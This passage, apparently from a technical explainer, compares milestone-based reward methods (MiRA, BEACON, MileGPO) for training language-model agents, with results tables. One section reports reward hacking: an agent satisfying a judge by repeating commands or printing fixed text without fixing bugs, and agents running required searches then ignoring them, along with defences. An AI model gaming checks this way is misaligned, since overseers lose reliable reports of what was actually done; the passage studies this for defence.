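| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes four per task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a network trained on its judgements | Designers tried several values and kept the best |
| BEACON | The designers or the benchmark's authors | Rules written for each benchmark | The same for every milestone |
| MileGPO | States that successful attempts passed through | A match with one of those states | A formula with weights set by the designers |

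### Four subgoals for every web task

The Google DeepMind researchers who designed MiRA tested their agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a forum, a map, a shop and the code-hosting site GitLab. They first looked at how existing agents failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in almost half of its attempts, often by repeating the same few actions.

Gemini also wrote the subgoals. It received the task and a screenshot of the starting page, and had to list exactly four steps. When the task was to ask for recommendations for running shoes under $100, its subgoals were to open the r/sports forum, start a new post, write the request and submit it. People wrote two example lists for each type of website, about ten in total, and revised the prompt until the subgoals predicted success well.

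The simplest use of these lists requires no training. At every step, Gemini checks which subgoals it has reached, whether it has finished the current one and what remains. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%.

MiRA uses the subgoals to train a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B:

1. The agent attempts many tasks, and Gemini checks which subgoals it has reached at each step.
2. A program converts the successful attempts into progress scores from 0 to 1, rising in a straight line between subgoals. If the agent reaches the first of four subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 6, its progress is 0.25 at step 2, 0.375 at step 4 and 0.5 at step 6.
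3. A separate network, the potential critic, learns to predict this score from the current page and the actions so far.
4. During training, the agent's reward for each step is

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

Here r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, P is the predicted progress, and α sets the size of the subgoal reward.

This looks like potential-based shaping, but the potential doesn't return to zero when an attempt ends, so an agent that fails keeps what it has earned. Ignoring discounting, an agent that reaches a predicted progress of 0.75 and then fails keeps 0.23 points if α is 0.3, compared with 1.3 for a success. If α is 0.8, it keeps 0.6 points, compared with 1.8. The designers tested how much this matters:

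| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With α at 0.5 or above, the agent did worse than it did without subgoal rewards. The designers attribute this to the agent learning to make progress on subgoals at the expense of finishing tasks. Counting the subgoals completed at each setting would test this explanation. The designers describe these tasks as a held-out validation set, but all five percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the benchmark. They may therefore have chosen α on the same tasks they used for the final results.

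With α at 0.3 and the full training programme, MiRA succeeded on 43.0% of tasks. The same model reached 30.9% when trained only to imitate successful attempts, and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only the final outcome. Removing the potential critic from MiRA lowered its score to about 35%, so the subgoals account for most of its advantage over WebRL. MiRA improved most over WebRL on the administration pages of an online shop, where success rose from 40.0% to 54.3%, and did not improve on the map.

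The agent became much better at these tasks than Gemini, which supplied its subgoals but completed only 23.0% of the tasks by itself. Listing the steps for a task such as posting on a forum is evidently easier than carrying them out without a mistake.

When an agent completed all four subgoals on Gemini's list, it had also completed the task 79% of the time. Only 60% of successful attempts completed all four, so a rule requiring every subgoal would have rejected the other 40%. These figures come from an agent already trained with MiRA, and they might be lower for one that had never earned rewards for following the lists.

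After training, the agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, down from 33%. But it stopped with a wrong answer more often, in about 31% of attempts. The designers attribute this increase partly to the language model that judged success during training, which often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was correct. Other trained agents showed the same tendency, so the subgoal rewards probably weren't the main cause.

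### Splitting an attempt at its milestones

BEACON addresses a weakness of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average, then gives every action in that attempt the same credit. If all the attempts in a group fail, they get zero credit and the model learns nothing from them. If an attempt begins well but ends badly, GRPO discourages the good beginning along with the rest.

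Wang and colleagues measured both problems on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO gave them the same reward as attempts that reached none.

BEACON cuts each attempt into segments, each ending when the detector reports a milestone. A step at time t in a segment that ends at time t_k earns

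r = R × 0.95^(t_k − t)

where R is the milestone reward. The step that reaches the milestone earns the full R and earlier steps earn less. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON then compares each step with the average step in the same segment of other attempts that got at least as far.

Suppose R is 1, and one attempt reaches the first milestone in 3 steps while another takes 10. The average reward per step is 0.95 in the fast attempt and 0.80 in the slow one, so the group average is about 0.88. All three steps of the fast attempt get positive credit, from 0.03 to 0.12, while the first step of the slow attempt gets −0.25. This credit doesn't depend on what happens after the milestone.

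Finally, BEACON adds the ordinary GRPO credit, which does depend on the final outcome. It weights the two equally, but the published settings omit R, so readers can't tell how much a milestone contributes.

The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. GiGPO, a rival method, uses no milestones and compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
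|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 21.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% | 45.3% |

In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out simulated experiments, such as measuring a melting point. BEACON's advantage over GRPO was largest on ALFWorld's longest tasks, where BEACON scored 92.9% and GRPO scored 53.5%. All of these results come from a single random seed.

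#### What the milestones contributed

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of BEACON with one part changed:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Detector misses half the milestones | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Milestones at random steps | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the step that reaches a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal reward for every step in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
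| No credit from the final outcome | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Cutting attempts at random steps gave almost no improvement over GRPO, so 17 of BEACON's 19 points of improvement on ALFWorld depended on knowing where the real milestones were. The experiments didn't include an agent trained with GRPO on the sum of the milestone rewards and the final reward. As in the comparison of h-DQN with DQN, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the extra information and how much from the way BEACON uses it.

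When trained without credit from the final outcome, the ALFWorld agent succeeded only 23.4% of the time, far less often than an agent trained without milestones. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later.

BEACON's design assumes that once an agent has reached a milestone, it hardly matters how it got there. This assumption failed in the 2017 experiment, where the robot arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking difficult. Picking up a mug in a text game is less prone to such problems, but the agent can still pick up the wrong object or use too many steps. On WebShop, reaching the milestones is closer to completing the task, and the agent did well even without the outcome reward.

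#### Does the detector need manual annotation?

Wang and colleagues write that the detector "does not require learned models or manual annotation", because it uses changes that the environment already reports. This holds in the sense that nobody had to label individual attempts. But people still decided what counts as a milestone on each benchmark:

- **ALFWorld.** The game describes the result of each action in text, and the detector looks for patterns that indicate, for example, that the agent has picked up or heated an object. Someone had to choose which changes matter and write the patterns.
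- **WebShop.** The detector looks for moves to a page that brings the agent closer to the product. Someone had to know the order in which a shopper goes through the pages.
- **ScienceWorld.** The environment itself reports when the agent completes a subgoal, and the detector passes this on. BEACON's designers had little to write because the benchmark's authors had already done it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is specific to each task and requires domain knowledge to design. BEACON's largest improvement over GiGPO, 19.5 points, came on ScienceWorld, where the benchmark's creators had supplied the subgoals.

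### Milestones inferred from success and failure

MileGPO finds candidate milestones in the agent's own attempts, without a list of subgoals or a detector written for a particular benchmark. The agent attempts a task eight times, and a program merges the attempts into one map of the states visited and the actions that connect them. Any state in a successful attempt, apart from the final one, is a candidate milestone. A state that appears only in failed attempts is a candidate trap if it keeps recurring.

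The map comes from an earlier method, GraphGPO, which gives an action more credit the closer the resulting state is to a successful ending. But two actions often lead to states at the same distance from one, as did 54% of the pairs that Qian and colleagues compared on ALFWorld and 73% on WebShop. MileGPO uses milestones to choose between such actions.

Each candidate state's score is mainly the sum of two numbers: how much higher the success rate is among attempts that visit the state than across the whole group, and the share of successful attempts that visit it. A smaller term favours states with many connections. An action earns extra credit for bringing the agent closer to a high-scoring milestone and loses credit for bringing it closer to a trap.

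#### Why association with success isn't enough

Successful attempts contain many useless steps. In one WebShop example, the agent bought the right shirt after 28 steps, but 22 of them left the product page unchanged. The agent kept clicking on things like "classic fit", which wasn't an available option. Because the attempt succeeded, every step is associated with success, including these clicks.

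The problem is worst when successes are rare. Suppose only one of eight attempts succeeds, and it is also the only one that detours from page A to a useless page B and back. The success rate is 100% among attempts that visited B and 12.5% overall, so B scores 0.875 for the difference. It scores another 1 because every successful attempt visited it. A page that all eight attempts had to pass through scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so it ranks below the useless page.

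MileGPO therefore applies two further checks:

- **Comparison with alternatives.** If three attempts choose one link on a page and all succeed, while five choose another and one succeeds, the first link has an advantage of 80 percentage points. Qian and colleagues point out that this isn't an estimate of cause and effect. With eight attempts, it can also rest on a single one.
- **Local progress.** The program adds the change in distance to the goal, in steps, to the difference in success rate, and subtracts a penalty if the action fails more often than the alternatives. Going from A to B moves the agent one step further away, so the total is −1 + 0.875 = −0.125, and B fails the check.

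The next step depends on settings the designers chose separately for each benchmark. On ALFWorld, a candidate without local progress loses its whole score. On WebShop, the program also keeps any candidate that at least half of the successful attempts visited, so it would keep page B.

The table shows what each part added. The ALFWorld results are for task configurations that did not occur in training.

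| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones and traps with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighted and checked (full MileGPO) | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Milestones with equal weight did slightly worse than no milestones. On ALFWorld, they helped only when the program also checked for progress, which supports Qian and colleagues' point about coincidence. But Qian and colleagues removed the two checks together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The differences of one or two points could also be chance, because they trained each version once and tested it three times. GraphGPO's designers had reported 78.7% on WebShop, about the same as full MileGPO, but Qian and colleagues got only 74.8% when they ran it themselves.

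Qian and colleagues also tested milestones on 569 pairs of actions from WebShop attempts. Both actions in a pair started from the same state and got equal credit from GraphGPO, but one came from a successful attempt and the other from a failed one. Milestones with equal weight ranked the action from the successful attempt higher in 17.0% of the pairs, and weighted milestones did so in 26.5%. In most pairs, the milestones left the tie unresolved or favored the action from the failed attempt, at least without the two further checks.

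MileGPO also rewards the agent for approaching a milestone without penalising it for moving away, the same flaw that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can change which policy is best. Circling is less attractive here because MileGPO doesn't add up these rewards over an attempt. It compares each action only with others from the same state, so an action gets no credit for making another approach possible.

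### Agents that go through the motions

The clearest measured case of a language-model agent exploiting milestone rewards is in *Lean4AgenticRL*, where Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs and use a command line. A model first plans its work in stages, such as reproducing the bug or verifying the fix. Another model translates the plan into formal requirements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Code checks some of the requirements, and a language model judges the rest.

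Some stages required the agent to keep testing and correcting its solution. The agent learned to satisfy the judge without fixing anything, by running the same command several times or printing a fixed message. To prevent this, the designers penalized specific patterns, including running the same command a third time in a row and using scripts that only print fixed text.

They then trained a version without these penalties. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the model had before training, and made 18.7% more tool calls than the version with penalties. It solved 49.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, compared with 56.0% for the version with penalties and 44.0% for the model before training. The exploit thus cancelled about half of the improvement.

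The designers had already limited the stage rewards so that they couldn't outweigh the result. A successful attempt earns 1, plus or minus 0.5 for each stage, and a failed one earns −1, plus or minus 0.2. The best step in a failed attempt therefore earns −0.8, which is less than the 0.5 for the worst step in a successful one.

This limit doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails. All rewards are then either −0.8 or −1.2, and because the training method rescales them according to their spread, using 0.02 instead of 0.2 would produce the same training signal. On the very problems the agent can't yet solve, an attempt can score higher than the others only by satisfying the judge. The designers used stage rewards only for groups where every attempt failed and groups where at least 75% succeeded, because the final result gives less reliable guidance in those cases.

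With the penalties, Wang, Friedland and colleagues saw almost none of the penalised behaviour, but the agent could still use tricks that aren't on the list. The judge can also make mistakes. Another language model checked 5,912 stage rewards and found 4.8% of them wrong, often because the judge had seen only part of the record. An agent that learns to cause such mistakes could earn rewards without breaking any of the listed rules.

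Research agents have a similar problem, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls tool-call hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an agent that runs a search because the procedure requires one, then ignores the results and guesses the answer from what it already knew. Its suggested defences include checking each tool call separately and using a stronger model as a critic during training.

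Another defence changes how the rewards for individual steps are combined. If an agent receives their sum, it can increase its total by adding easy steps that score well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the lowest future reward instead. With step rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding another step worth 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The method substantially reduced the exploitation of process reward models, networks trained to score each step of a solution. It wouldn't stop an agent that can get undeserved high scores at every step.

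### Who does the specifying now?

Writing subgoals takes much less human work than it used to. h-DQN's six objects covered one room of one game, while Gemini wrote subgoals from about ten examples for the 1,237 tasks used to train the first version of MiRA's potential critic. Most of the knowledge behind these subgoals came from Gemini's training data, including text by people who had explained how to use forums and online shops without any agent in mind.

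MileGPO also relies on training data, even though it doesn't ask a language model for subgoals. It can't find a milestone until at least one attempt succeeds. Before MileGPO training, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed about 4% of ALFWorld tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, about 28% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward far too rarely to find milestones this way, so Rafati and Noelle had to give their agent edges to practise on first.

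MileGPO replaces the list of subgoals with a formula that has 27 numerical settings. Many of these are set to 1, but four differ between ALFWorld and WebShop. A person still has to adjust the settings, although this requires less knowledge of the task than writing a list does.

Only BEACON clearly left the specification of milestones to a benchmark's creators, and only on ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld and WebShop, BEACON used its own handwritten rules, which could be simple because the text output of these environments follows a predictable format. Ordinary websites and software have no standard signal that an agent has made progress, so MiRA and *Lean4AgenticRL* needed a language model to judge it. Reliably detecting that an agent has reached a subgoal has therefore become harder than naming the subgoal.

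All of these benchmarks involve activities that people have written about at length, such as shopping, housework and programming. A language model would have much less to draw on for a company's internal software with no public documentation, so a person might again have to write the list of subgoals.
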